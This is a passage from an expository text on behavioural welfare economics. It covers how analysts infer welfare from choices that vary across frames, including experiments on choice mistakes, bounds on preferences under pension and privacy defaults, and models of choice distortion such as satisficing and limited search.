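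Restricting the evidence works better for procrastination. P\* implied that a reward 30 days away had to be worth about 4.7 times as much as a reward today, because the evidence included plans made in many steps. Bernheim and Rangel analyze the case where we keep only situations in which the person commits to a whole plan at one moment. With the same numbers, the later reward then needs to be only about 5 percent larger. More generally, under this restriction, the best plans for spending a starting budget are exactly those the person would pick at the first moment.

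The first moment's choices prevail because only they cover the whole plan. Nobody can choose what they consumed in the past, so later choices provide no evidence about how the person would weigh that consumption at the time of those choices. The result therefore does not vindicate long-term planning.

An analyst could instead trust simple choices, such as those between two options, because people probably process them better. But choices from pairs can form a cycle, as they do in Bernheim and Rangel's Example 1, where the choice from the larger menu breaks the cycle.

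Another option is to follow the majority of frames, ignoring the exceptions when someone nearly always takes x over y. However, there is no natural way to count frames, because an analyst can create as many as they like by varying trivial details. Weighting frames by how often the person meets them in daily life may give a different answer from counting each frame once. A rare frame may also be the best evidence of welfare, for instance if the person understands the options only when they are presented in one unusual format.

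### Letting people settle their own contradictions

An alternative is to ask the person which choice should count. Bernheim and Rangel call the answer a meta-choice, and doubt that it can settle much. In the Thursday and Friday example, the person has to make the meta-choice on Thursday or earlier, because one of the two competing decisions is already past by Friday. The person is then still at a distance from the reward, as in Thursday's choice, and so can't judge impartially whether that distance helps or hurts.

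A meta-choice is also made in a frame. To ask someone whether the list with a first or the list with b first should count, we have to mention one of the lists first. If the order affects the answer, we need a further choice to decide which order should count, and there is no logical place to stop. The analyst could declare that the meta-choice takes priority, but no choice can justify that declaration.

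A stronger argument for asking is that people who see their contradictory choices side by side know more than they did when they made them. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) relied on this in an experiment with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. For each of six standard rules of rational choice, participants first decided whether to have the rule applied to a decision or to make the decision themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had accepted a rule and then broken it saw the rule and their choices together. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither, and any of these decisions could determine their pay.

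About 85 percent of people accepted each rule, but they broke the rules no less often than those who didn't. Across 468 violations, people changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 percent, and left the contradiction unresolved in 37 percent.

People might revise their choices just because they see a message that they have broken a rule. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Only about 10 percent accepted these. The table shows how often people who had accepted and broken a rule changed their lottery choices to fit it.

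| Rule | What it requires | Changed to fit the rule | Changed to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick p from p, q and r, pick p from p and q | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | If you pick p over q and q over r, pick p over r | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Consistency | Make the same choice every time | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Branch independence | Don't switch when a part shared by both lotteries changes | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
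| Independence | Don't switch when both lotteries are mixed equally with a third | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Stochastic dominance | Pick the lottery more likely to pay above any given amount | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

The overall figure is 47 percent, but the results vary a lot by rule. For irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, people clearly favoured the real rule over its opposite. For independence the gap is small, and it vanished when Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit independence and its opposite equally often, 31 percent of the time each. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule and found solid evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for just two rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Their new sample of 451 people confirmed the result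 for irrelevant alternatives, with smaller effects.

Breaking the other rules is not good evidence that people want to break them. Ninety percent of people accepted stochastic dominance, more than any other rule, and hardly anyone could want a lottery that is worse in every respect. Many people probably couldn't see that they had broken it, even after an explanation, and Bayle and colleagues also suspect that complexity played a part. Independence is more open to dispute. Bayle and colleagues cite work by Humphrey and Kruse from 2024 and 2025 in which people kept violating it after reading a well-known argument in its favour. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that only a handful of recent experiments address the question, and that all involve some teaching or "preaching".

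In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked people about their contradictions without first having them accept a rule. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presenting the same gamble in different ways, such as in two stages or with the stages already combined. They then showed students pairs of their own choices and asked whether it made sense for the two to be the same or different. About half of these pairs were already consistent and served as a placebo.

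Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, 46.0 percent of inconsistent choices led to a revision, compared with 1.9 percent of placebo pairs. Contradictions between frames fell from 22.4 percent of those possible to 8.4 percent, and cycles fell from 38.1 percent to 5.3 percent. But students let outcomes that could no longer happen affect their choices as often at the end as at the start. This behavior may therefore reflect something they care about, though economists disagree about whether such reference points matter to welfare.

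The placebo shows that students did not simply change their answers whenever someone asked about them. It can't rule out that showing students two conflicting answers and asking whether they should match may itself suggest that they should. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that every method of this kind puts some pressure on participants. The choices were also hypothetical, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck paid people according to their choices.

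An analyst therefore has decent grounds for excluding a choice that the person withdraws on reconsideration, at least for simple rules, but no grounds for favoring either choice when the person leaves the contradiction unresolved. Some of the people who did so in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory were probably just tired. Participants left 31 percent of contradictions unresolved at the first opportunity and 40 percent at the last, though a difference of that size could be chance.

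### Brain scans and other evidence besides choice

Evidence other than choices can help identify a misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who picks x after hearing a description of the options, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, or that a scan shows damage to the person's visual system, we should trust the choice of x. A simple test of what the person knew might work just as well. This evidence only helps us decide which choices to exclude, and the remaining choices still determine what is better.

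Their main application is addiction. They argue that the brain has a system for learning which cues predict rewards, and that drugs make it malfunction when a person encounters drug-related cues. Choices made around those cues are therefore based on faulty information, so analysts should rely on choices made away from them, such as decisions to commit in advance.

*Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Zhu, 2026), a conceptual paper with no new measurements, examines how far such arguments can go. Brain data can separate two theories that predict the same choices but different brain activity. For this to support a conclusion about welfare, the measurement has to track what researchers think it tracks, and they have to rule out or openly acknowledge rival theories with different implications. They also have to state their standard of welfare and justify using the evidence for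 the particular policy.

Brain data don't help set the standard of welfare. A scan might show that a cigarette packet shifts a smoker's decision away from long-term goals and towards immediate relief, but not that the long-term goals are the ones that count. Zhu similarly argues that the internal reward signals of AI systems trained on human feedback don't measure welfare. Brain data may also be unnecessary, since surveys already find that most smokers want to stop, and the case for Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 used no neural measurements.

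### Is there a true preference to find?

Most of these criteria make more sense if people have a settled preference that bad frames obscure. The economist Robert Sugden thinks economists have no good evidence that they do. Suppose you win a prize and can take either €100 or a 50 percent chance of €250. You might see both as gains and take the €100. Or you might think of yourself as already €100 richer and deciding whether to risk that money for an equal chance of gaining another €150. That could make the gamble more or less appealing, depending on your attitude to losses. Neither way of looking at it is a misunderstanding. If your choice depends on which one you adopt, Sugden sees no reason to think that one choice is your true preference and the other a bias.

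The rules of rational choice don't determine which ranking of options is a person's own, because many different rankings satisfy them. Someone who revises their choices under questioning may be forming a preference on the spot. Sugden accepts that a public health service may need a consistent measure of how good different outcomes are, and can construct one from inconsistent answers. But officials should then present their adjustments to those answers as their own judgments, because they haven't discovered what patients really want.

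Bernheim suspects that "true preferences" are fictions, and that people weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question. The weights may depend on the context, so even perfectly informed judgments can conflict. He still defers to informed choices, because it is the person's own life and nobody else has direct access to how it feels. His method excludes choices that rest on misunderstandings, then applies P\* to the rest.

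If you understand the prize under both descriptions, Bernheim would admit both choices and leave the options unranked, which is hard to object to even from Sugden's side. They disagree about whether welfare should be judged by choices at all. Sugden has proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whatever people turn out to want. Bernheim's answer works well when the misunderstanding concerns a plain fact, such as what is in Norma's box. It helps less with the disease problem, where someone can know that saving 200 of 600 people means 400 deaths and still feel drawn to different programmes under the two descriptions. For that person, better information may never reduce the identified set to a single ranking.

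## Bounds on a population's preferences when each person is seen in one frame

P\* is defined by comparing one person's choices across frames, but analysts often see each person in only one frame. A new employee joins a pension scheme under whichever default applies that year, and each participant in the original disease problem read only one version. Goldin and Reck worked out what can be inferred from such data about how many people prefer each option. They treat this inference as a missing-data problem, like the one that arises when people drop out of a survey.

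### Manski's worst-case bounds

*Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988) uses a study of homelessness in Minneapolis as an example. Researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 now had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had a home, the share was 21 out of 106, or 20 percent. If all of them did, it was 63 out of 106, or 59 percent. We can't narrow this range without knowing something about the missing men.

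More generally, let p be the share of people whose outcome the researchers observe, and m the average outcome among those people. If every missing outcome lies between K₀ and K₁, the average for the whole population lies between

p·m + (1 − p)·K₀ and p·m + (1 − p)·K₁.

For a yes-or-no outcome, K₀ is 0 and K₁ is 1, so the gap between the bounds equals the share of people who are missing. The researchers also interviewed 31 women but found only 14 of them again, 3 of whom had a home. The bounds for women are therefore wider, at 10 to 65 percent.

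A bigger survey would not narrow these bounds if the same share went missing. Researchers usually get a single number by assuming that the missing people are like the others, which gives 21 out of 64, or 33 percent, for the men. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, points out that the data can't refute this assumption. It could easily be wrong here, since a man with an address is probably easier to find.

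Some researchers see little use in such wide ranges. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but later decided it gave error figures too large to be useful. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) replies that researchers who get wide bounds from credible assumptions should accept that they can't conclude as much as they would like. Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds but make the conclusion less credible.

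### Consistent choosers as the observed group

Goldin and Reck's main example is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. Suppose 40 percent of customers allow this when the policy is opt-in, meaning the company can use their data only if they give permission, and 65 percent allow it when the policy is opt-out, meaning the company can use their data unless they refuse. Each customer sees only one policy.

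Some customers, the consistent choosers, would make the same choice under both policies, and Goldin and Reck treat those choices as revealing the customers' preferences. Everyone else's choice depends on the policy, so their preferences are missing, like the outcomes of the men the Minneapolis researchers never found. Those researchers knew which men were missing, but we don't know whose preferences are missing here. If a customer shares data under the opt-out policy, we can't tell whether they wanted to share or just never changed the setting.

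Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- *Separability:* the policy is only a frame, so it doesn't change which option a person prefers.
- *Exogeneity:* the frame a person sees is unrelated to how that person would choose in either frame. Random assignment guarantees this.
- *The consistency principle:* anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
- *Monotonicity:* if the frame changes people's choices, it changes all of them in the same direction. In this example, nobody would share under opt-in but refuse under opt-out.

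With two options and both frames admitted, the consistency principle is the same step we used to get from P\* to rewards. Monotonicity is a new assumption, and it lets us count the consistent choosers without knowing who they are.

The last two assumptions would hold if some customers consider both options and pick the one they prefer, while the rest consider only the default. Anyone who shares under opt-in must then have considered both options and preferred sharing, so they would also share under opt-out. Many other models of default effects also satisfy these assumptions, and the analyst doesn't have to choose between these models.

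### From two percentages to a set of preferences

Monotonicity leaves three kinds of customer.

| Kind of customer | Under opt-in | Under opt-out | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shares | Shares | Shares | 40% |
| Always refuses | Refuses | Refuses | 35% |
| Follows the default | Refuses | Shares | 25% |

Only people who always share will share under opt-in, so they make up 40 percent. Similarly, the 35 percent who refuse under opt-out must be those who always refuse. Exogeneity lets us combine these two figures even though they come from different customers, which leaves 25 percent who follow the default.

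Consistent choosers are therefore 75 percent of customers, and 40 out of 75, or 53 percent, prefer to share. To write this generally, let Y(1) be the share of people who choose option 1 in the frame that favours it, and Y(0) the share who choose it in the other frame. Then

share of consistent choosers who prefer option 1 = Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)).

If we assume that people swayed by a default have no real preference, the analysis ends here. Otherwise, we also have to allow for what those people, the other 25 percent, might prefer. If none of them want to share, 40 percent of all customers do, and if all of them want to, 65 percent do. The proportion of customers who want to share therefore lies between Y(0) and Y(1). As in Manski's bound, the gap equals the proportion of people whose preferences are missing.

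### When some people go against the frame

The conclusion that the true figure lies between the two observed ones depends on monotonicity. This assumption fails if some customers would share their data when the company asks permission but refuse when it assumes it has permission. Goldin and Reck call such people frame-defiers.

Let α be the share of defiers. The 40 percent who share under opt-in include the defiers, so only 40 percent minus α always share. The 35 percent who refuse under opt-out also include them, so only 35 percent minus α always refuse. Therefore α can be at most 35 percent. At that limit, 5 percent of customers always share, nobody always refuses, 60 percent follow the default and 35 percent defy it. The share who prefer sharing could then be anything from 5 to 100 percent, depending on what the followers and defiers want.

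Without monotonicity, the population share lies between Y(0) + Y(1) − 1 and Y(0) + Y(1), cut off at 0 and 1. If the two observed shares add up to 1, every population share from 0 to 1 is consistent with the data.

The analyst may be willing to assume an upper limit on α instead of assuming that it is zero. The proof of these bounds implies that each one then moves outward by that limit. For example, if at most 5 percent of customers are defiers, between 35 and 70 percent prefer to share.

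The 53 percent figure for consistent choosers also changes. Under random assignment, defiers make up the same proportion of each frame's group, so they inflate the apparent numbers who always share and who always refuse by the same amount. This pulls the estimate towards one half, so the true share is at least 53 percent and could be as high as 100 percent.

Without monotonicity, most people may even prefer an option that only a minority chooses in either frame. Suppose 55 percent choose option 1 in frame 0 and 60 percent choose it in frame 1. The population could look like this:

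| Share of people | Choice in frame 0 | Choice in frame 1 | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Here 65 percent prefer option 0, but only 45 percent choose it in frame 0 and 40 percent in frame 1. In each frame, a different group of people who prefer option 0 fail to choose it. This could happen when the frames are different orders of a list, if some people are drawn to the first item and others to the last.

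### Who wants a pension?

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American health care and insurance firm that Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had studied. Before April 1998, new employees had to sign up for the company pension plan. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically at 3 percent of salary unless they opted out. Participation was 49.1 percent under opt-in and 85.9 percent under opt-out.

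The firm didn't assign employees to the two policies at random, so exogeneity requires people hired before and after the change to be alike. The two groups had similar observable characteristics. Separability would fail if employees took the default as advice from their employer. Goldin and Reck think this is unlikely, because employees who had joined under opt-in didn't move their contributions to the new default rate.

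Under all four assumptions, 49.1 percent of employees would always enrol and 14.1 percent would never enrol. Consistent choosers therefore make up 63.2 percent of employees, and 77.7 percent of them prefer to enrol. The table shows what different assumptions imply for the whole workforce. Each row after the second adds one assumption to the basic four.

| Assumptions | Employees swayed by the default who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
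|---|---|---|
| The basic four without monotonicity | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| The basic four | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Consistency unrelated to preference | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Consistency not negatively correlated with preferring to enrol | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| Consistency unrelated to preference among similar employees | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Stakes alone decide who is consistent among similar employees | 56.1% | 69.2% |

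The data provide some evidence against the third row. Goldin and Reck divided employees into groups by pay, age, sex and race. In groups where more employees chose consistently, a larger share of the consistent choosers preferred to enrol. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. If the same pattern holds within groups, employees who follow the default want the pension less often than consistent choosers do, which is the assumption in the fourth row.

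The fifth row uses these groups to get a single estimate. Goldin and Reck assume that, within each group, people who follow the default have the same preferences as the consistent choosers. They then average across groups, weighting each by its share of the workforce. The estimate falls from 77.7 to 75.0 percent because employees who follow the default tend to belong to groups that want the pension less.

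The last row comes from a fully specified model in which making an active choice takes effort, so people do it only if the better option is sufficiently better for them. Employees who follow the default therefore have little at stake. Some would be slightly better off enrolled and others slightly better off not enrolled, so their preferences are closer to an even split. The model also assumes that the effort is the same for everyone in a group and that the benefits of enrolling follow a normal distribution.

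Sampling error is small for most of these figures. The 77.7 and 75.0 percent estimates have standard errors below one percentage point, although the 69.2 percent estimate has one of 3.5 points. By contrast, the bounds under the basic four assumptions are almost 37 points apart. A large majority in favour of enrolling is plausible, but establishing it requires the extra assumptions about people who follow the default, because the basic four also allow for a share just under half.

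### Do defaults push everyone the same way?

In every group Goldin and Reck studied, participation was higher under opt-out. A fall in any group would have refuted monotonicity, but a rise doesn't show that it holds. If 40 percent of a group followed the default and 10 percent defied it, participation would still rise by 30 points.

Seeing the same people in both frames helps us estimate how many are defiers. When LeBoeuf and Shafir gave students both versions of the disease problem, about 7 percent switched in the opposite direction to the usual effect. Some may have answered carelessly, but we can use 7 percent as a rough upper limit on the share of defiers. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, the share of people who prefer the certain option would then lie between 15 and 79 percent, instead of between the observed 22 and 72 percent.

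Some models of framing have monotonicity built in. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025), framing an option, such as by highlighting it, can make it seem better. If highlighting never makes an option seem worse, someone who picks x while only y is highlighted should still pick x when the highlight moves to x. Choices that break this rule would be evidence against the model.

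Evidence from Dutch pensions shows that monotonicity also depends on how the analyst defines the outcome. In *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (2025), de Bresser and Knoef ran a randomised survey experiment in which people could keep their pension contributions unchanged, or suspend or double them for one, three or five years. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share choosing it by 22 percentage points, and making a three-year doubling the default raised its share by about as much. An earlier version, *Heterogeneous Default Effects on Retirement Saving* (2019), puts the starting share at less than 10 percent.

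Average savings rose or fell depending on what people would have chosen without the default. Someone who would have left their contributions alone saves more if they accept a three-year doubling, while someone who would have doubled them for five years saves less. So even if everyone moves towards the default, they don't all save more. Goldin and Reck's version of monotonicity covers a choice between two options, where this problem doesn't arise. De Bresser and Knoef report no direct test in their abstract of whether anyone moved away from the default.

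In the experiment, different defaults also swayed different people. The suspension default had the strongest effect on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, and the doubling default had an especially strong effect on impulsive people. This makes it risky to assume that consistent choosers are typical of everyone else. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* gives further reason to doubt that assumption. Employees who stayed at the 12 percent default, which was probably a poor choice for them, earned about a third less than would be expected from their contribution rate.

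It is less clear that people follow a default because they have little at stake. *The Effects of Nudging on Pension Savings Decisions* (Zijlstra, de Bresser and Knoef, 2020) reports that people for whom a default may be unsuitable choose it just as often as others. If people weighed the stakes correctly, those whom the default suited worst should have been the most likely to leave it. But they may not realise that it suits them badly. The *Online Appendix* by Goldin and Reck (2018) considers people who look at the options only if they expect to gain enough from doing so. Someone who wrongly believes the default is best may never look, however much is at stake. To work out what such people prefer, the analyst would also need to know what they believe.

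When most people reject a default, the bounds can be informative without any of these extra assumptions. In *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found that automatic enrolment of low-income employees in Germany's public pension system raised participation by 23 percentage points, but most people actively opted out. Under monotonicity and the consistency principle, everyone who opted out prefers not to take part, so most people have that preference whatever the rest want. The effect on participation was stronger among people who didn't know whether they were enrolled, which fits the idea that many of those who stay in have not made an active choice.

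### Changing how easily people are swayed

An analyst can learn more about people who follow the default by making some of them choose consistently. Goldin and Reck use the term *decision quality instrument* for anything that does this without changing people's preferences. Examples include giving people more time and simplifying a form. An experimenter could instead make some people memorise a ten-digit number before choosing, which should make them more susceptible to the default.

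Suppose the internet company in the privacy example also tests a simpler form, and gives each version to a random group of customers.

| | Usual form | Simpler form |
|---|---|---|
| Share data under opt-in | 40% | 45% |
| Share data under opt-out | 65% | 50% |
| Consistent choosers | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent choosers who prefer sharing | 53% | 47% |

If the simpler form makes nobody less consistent, it makes an extra 20 percent of customers consistent. The proportion who always share rises from 40 to 45 percent, and the proportion who always refuse rises from 35 to 50 percent. So 5 out of 20, or 25 percent, of the newly consistent customers prefer to share, compared with 53 percent of those who were consistent from the start.

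The calculation resembles the one economists use to estimate a treatment's effect among people whom an experiment induces to take it. It gives the preferences only of people whose consistency depends on the form. These are the people a regulator would want to know about when deciding whether to require the simpler form.

The simpler form doesn't change what people prefer, so the bounds from it apply to the whole population. With this form, the percentage of customers who prefer to share is between 45 and 50, compared with between 40 and 65 with the usual form. At least half of all customers therefore prefer not to share.

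To get a single number, the analyst has to guess what the last 5 percent want. Goldin and Reck suggest fitting a curve that relates preferences to the share of people who are consistent, and extending it to where everyone is consistent. With only two forms, the simplest curve is a straight line through 53 and 47 percent, which gives about 46 percent for the whole population. The data can't show whether the relationship stays linear that far.

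This method needs an instrument with a large effect. If a new form made only 2 percent of customers consistent, an error of one percentage point in the proportion who always share would change the estimate for those 2 percent by 50 points. The instrument must also leave preferences unchanged. Goldin and Reck suggest testing this on a choice with no framing effect, where the instrument shouldn't change what people choose. They had no such instrument for the pension data, but say that an employer could create one by giving some employees a simpler way to choose a plan or offering them financial counselling.

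### From preferences to gains and losses

The methods above estimate how many people prefer each option, but not how much better off it makes them. Goldin and Reck show how to measure this if the analyst also sees choices at different prices. The same methods can then estimate the share of people who prefer to buy at each price, and together these estimates form a demand curve without the framing effect.

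To work out who gains from a new default, we must also assume that ranking people by willingness to pay gives the same order in both frames, and that this order matches the ranking by their true valuations. Suppose a product costs $10, and a new default leads some people to buy it who value it at $9 on average. They lose $1 on average, though some may gain. Consistent choosers make the same choice under either default, so the change affects them only if going against a default is itself a nuisance.

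### When people make the same mistake in both frames

Like P\*, the consistency principle can't correct a mistake that people make in every observed frame. Suppose people choose between $100 today and $110 in a month, with one or the other set as the default. Some ignore the default but discount anything after today by an extra 20 percent. To them the $110 feels like $88, so they take the $100 whichever option is the default. The method counts them as preferring the $100, even if they would be better off waiting.

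The analyst could detect this bias by also offering the same people a choice between $100 in a year and $110 in a year and a month. If they choose to wait for the $110, the timing is a second frame. Goldin and Reck suggest removing the effect of the default separately for each pair of dates, then using the difference between the results to estimate the bias.

Most data sets lack such a comparison, including the one in the pension study. Goldin and Reck estimate that most consistent choosers who were under 30 and earned less than $20,000 preferred not to enrol. These employees may have given too little weight to retirement. They may also have expected to leave within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions. Groups whose members more often stayed for two years had a stronger preference for enrolment, and the relationship was very close. This supports the second explanation,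 but people who change jobs often may also be more impatient.

Impatience doesn't always break the consistency principle. If an impatient employee keeps putting off the decision but chooses well when they finally make it, the only harm comes from the default, and the method handles that correctly.

A mistake that people make in both frames shifts the bounds. In the pension study, 14.1 percent of employees would refuse to enrol under either default. If half of them would be better off enrolled, the true bounds are about 56 to 93 percent, compared with 49 to 86 percent on Goldin and Reck's assumptions. Participation would be the same in both cases, so we couldn't detect the mistake from the participation figures.

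## Recovering preferences when the distortion is known

P\* and the consistency principle can't correct a mistake that people make in every frame. An analyst who knows how the frames distort choices can correct it, but this requires a theory of the mistake, which choices can refute but not prove.

### Working backwards from displayed rankings

Rubinstein and Salant describe the mistake with a *distortion function* D. For each possible welfare ranking, D lists all the rankings that a person with that welfare ranking might display. The analyst goes through the possible welfare rankings one at a time and keeps those whose list contains every ranking the person has displayed. If Λ is the set of displayed rankings, the identified set is

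{≻ : Λ ⊆ D(≻)}.

Under the classical assumption, each list has a single entry, the welfare ranking itself. If D allows more distortions, its lists are longer and more welfare rankings are consistent with the data. If no ranking is consistent with the data, the data refute that D. An analyst with several theories of the distortion can drop the refuted ones and pool the rankings that remain under the others.

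Λ doesn't record which frame produced which ranking, or how often, so it suits an analyst who sees someone's answers vary but doesn't know why.

### Two contradictory reports that leave one ranking

Suppose someone ranks three political parties on two occasions, first as Left, Centre, Right and then as Centre, Right, Left. The analyst suspects that the person slightly misjudges how good each party is. Rubinstein and Salant model the parties as evenly spaced in value, with every misjudgement smaller than the gap between neighbours. Neighbours in the welfare ranking can then swap places if the person underrates the better one and overrates the worse one, but two parties with another between them can't.

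It follows that if a report ranks x first, y second and z third, then x really is better than z. If z were better than x, the report would rank the worst of the three above the best, wherever y belongs in the true ranking, and small errors can't do that.

So the first report shows that Left is better than Right, and the second that Centre is better than Left. The only ranking that satisfies both is Centre, Left, Right.

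The person never gave that ranking, so Naik and Reck's assumption that one of the displayed rankings is the true one would have excluded it. Using P\*, the analyst could have concluded only that Centre is better than Right. The contradiction also helped, because if the person had given the first report both times, the analyst would have learned only that Left is better than Right, which leaves three possible rankings.

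Some contradictions leave part of the ranking undetermined. In the running example, small errors imply that *a* and *b* are both better than *c*, but *a* and *b* are adjacent in both displayed rankings and could belong in either order. Rubinstein and Salant prove that the data leave a single ranking only if, for every pair of options, either some report puts a third option between the two or some third option is above both in one report and below both in another. The pair *a* and *b* meets neither condition, since *c* is always below them.

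The theory can also fail by ruling out every ranking. If the person had reported Left, Centre, Right and then the reverse, the theory would require Left to be both better and worse than Right.

### When the option ranked lower every time is better

Rubinstein and Salant invent another case in which a person ranks four options twice, first as c, b, a, d and then as d, b, a, c. Both rankings put b above a, so P\* does too. Rubinstein and Salant show that a theory of the person's mistakes can still imply that the person prefers a to b.

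The theory is that large mistakes come with smaller ones. If a person reverses two options, they also reverse everything between them, and that whole stretch of the ranking comes out backwards. Suppose b really is better than a, and consider where d could rank.

- If d is better than both, the first report reverses d and a. Since b lies between them, that report should also have a above b, but it doesn't.
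- If d is worse than both, the second report reverses b and d. Since a lies between them, that report should have a above b, and again it doesn't.

That leaves d between b and a. The same argument with the two reports exchanged puts c between b and a as well. If the true ranking is b, d, c, a, the first report reverses b and c, so it should have d between them, but it has d last. If the true ranking is b, c, d, a, the second report contradicts it in the same way. So b can't be better than a.

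Two welfare rankings remain possible: (*c*, *a*, *b*, *d*) and (*d*, *a*, *b*, *c*). Under either one, the person put *a* and *b* in the wrong order in both reports. One report is the true ranking in reverse, and the other swaps only *a* and *b*.

Every reward function that respects P\* has r(b) > r(a) here, so if the theory is right, the set built from P\* excludes the true reward function. Small independent errors can't explain these reports, because c would have to be both better and worse than d, but other theories might, and some of those could agree with P\*. An analyst needs good evidence about how a person makes mistakes before telling them that they prefer the option they have twice ranked lower, and two reports don't provide that evidence.

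### Taking the first option that is good enough

In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed that people often *satisfice*, meaning they go through the options in order and take the first one that is good enough. If none is good enough, a person with perfect recall goes back and takes the best option. A person with no recall takes the last one they looked at, like a recruiter whose earlier candidates have found other jobs.

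Rubinstein and Salant let the standard for "good enough" vary from day to day, unobserved by the analyst. In their example, a person always sees the options in alphabetical order, but their choices follow the ranking c, a, b on Mondays and a, c, b on Fridays. On Mondays the person passes over a and b to take c, so neither a nor b was good enough and c must be better than both. When c is missing on a Monday, the person goes back and takes a over b, so a is better than b. The welfare ranking is therefore c, a, b. On Fridays the person has lower standards and stops at a.

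The no-recall version can't explain Mondays. If neither a nor b was good enough, the person would have taken b, the last one seen.

With perfect recall, the analyst can sometimes recover the whole welfare ranking from a single day. This is possible if the theory fits the data and the top two options in some displayed ranking are in the opposite order from the list. The person must have rejected every option but one that day, then ranked the rejected options by how good they are.

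### Recording the frame

An analyst who can see the frames can use a theory of how each one distorts choices. In an example from Rubinstein and Salant, all rewards are positive, and a person who has seen n advertisements for an option chooses as if its reward were n times as large. Suppose the person takes *b* after seeing one advertisement for it and three for *a*. Then r(b) > 3r(a). If a fourth advertisement for *a* makes the person switch to *a*, then r(b) < 4r(a). The analyst can therefore learn roughly how many times better *b* is, which would be impossible from undistorted choices between the two.

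Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, build on this framework to ask when an analyst can tell which frame would help a person most. A nudge is a change of frame meant to improve someone's choices without removing any options. In their model, the welfare ranking ≻ and the frame f determine a single displayed ranking, d(≻, f). A welfare ranking stays in the identified set if it would have produced the ranking displayed in each observed frame. They also assume that every welfare ranking has at least one frame that leaves it undistorted, though different rankings may need different frames.

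They compare two models:

- *Perfect-recall satisficing:* the frame is the order of a list. The person takes the first available option that is among the k best overall, or the best available option if none of those k is on offer. The displayed ranking is the welfare ranking with its top k options rearranged into list order.
- *Limited search:* the frame is the set of options on the first page of search results. The person takes the best available option on that page and looks at the second page only if the first offers nothing available. The displayed ranking has all the first-page options on top, and each page is in welfare order.

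Unlike in the Monday and Friday example, k is now fixed and the analyst knows it.

In the running example, let k = 2 for the satisficer, who sees the list in the order *a*, *b*, *c* and then in the order *b*, *a*, *c*. For limited search, let the first page hold one item, which is *a* in the first framing and *b* in the second. The table shows the choices a person with each welfare ranking would make.

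| Welfare ranking | Satisficing, *a* listed first | Satisficing, *b* listed first | Limited search, *a* on first page | Limited search, *b* on first page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a, b, c | b, a, c | a, b, c | b, a, c |
| b, a, c | a, b, c | b, a, c | a, b, c | b, a, c |
| a, c, b | a, c, b | a, c, b | a, c, b | b, a, c |
| c, a, b | a, c, b | a, c, b | a, c, b | b, c, a |
| b, c, a | b, c, a | b, c, a | a, b, c | b, c, a |
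| c, b, a | b, c, a | b, c, a | a, c, b | b, c, a |

The person displayed the ranking a, b, c in the first frame and b, a, c in the second. Under either model, only the first two rows match these rankings, so both models give the same identified set. That set contains the two strict rankings that P\* already allowed, so a theory of the distortion adds very little in this case.

The models leave *a* and *b* unranked for different reasons. For the satisficer, both options are good enough, so the list order determines the choice, and no reordering would reveal which one the person prefers. Under limited search, *a* and *b* have never appeared on the same page, and putting *c* on the first page would settle their ranking.

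### When the best frame can be found

Benkert and Netzer compare two frames across every menu and every welfare ranking still in the identified set. One frame is at least as good as another if it never leads to a worse choice.

An analyst can sometimes find the best frame before learning the full ranking. Suppose someone with the welfare ranking *c, a, b, d* searches a site that shows two items per page. With *a* and *b* on the first page, the person displays the ranking *a, b, c, d*, which shows that *a* is better than *b* and *c* is better than *d*. With *a* and *d* on the first page, the person displays the ranking *a, d, c, b*, which shows that *a* is better than *d* and *c* is better than *b*. Four welfare rankings remain possible, but *a* and *c* are the top two items in all of them, so the best frame puts *a* and *c* on the first page.

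Benkert and Netzer prove that complete data reveal a best frame exactly when the welfare ranking is *identifiable*, meaning that every other ranking would produce different choices in at least one frame. If the ranking is identifiable, complete data rule out every other ranking, and any frame that doesn't distort the remaining one is best. If it isn't, some second ranking produces the same choices in every frame. A best frame would have to leave both rankings undistorted, which is impossible because they would then produce different choices in that frame.

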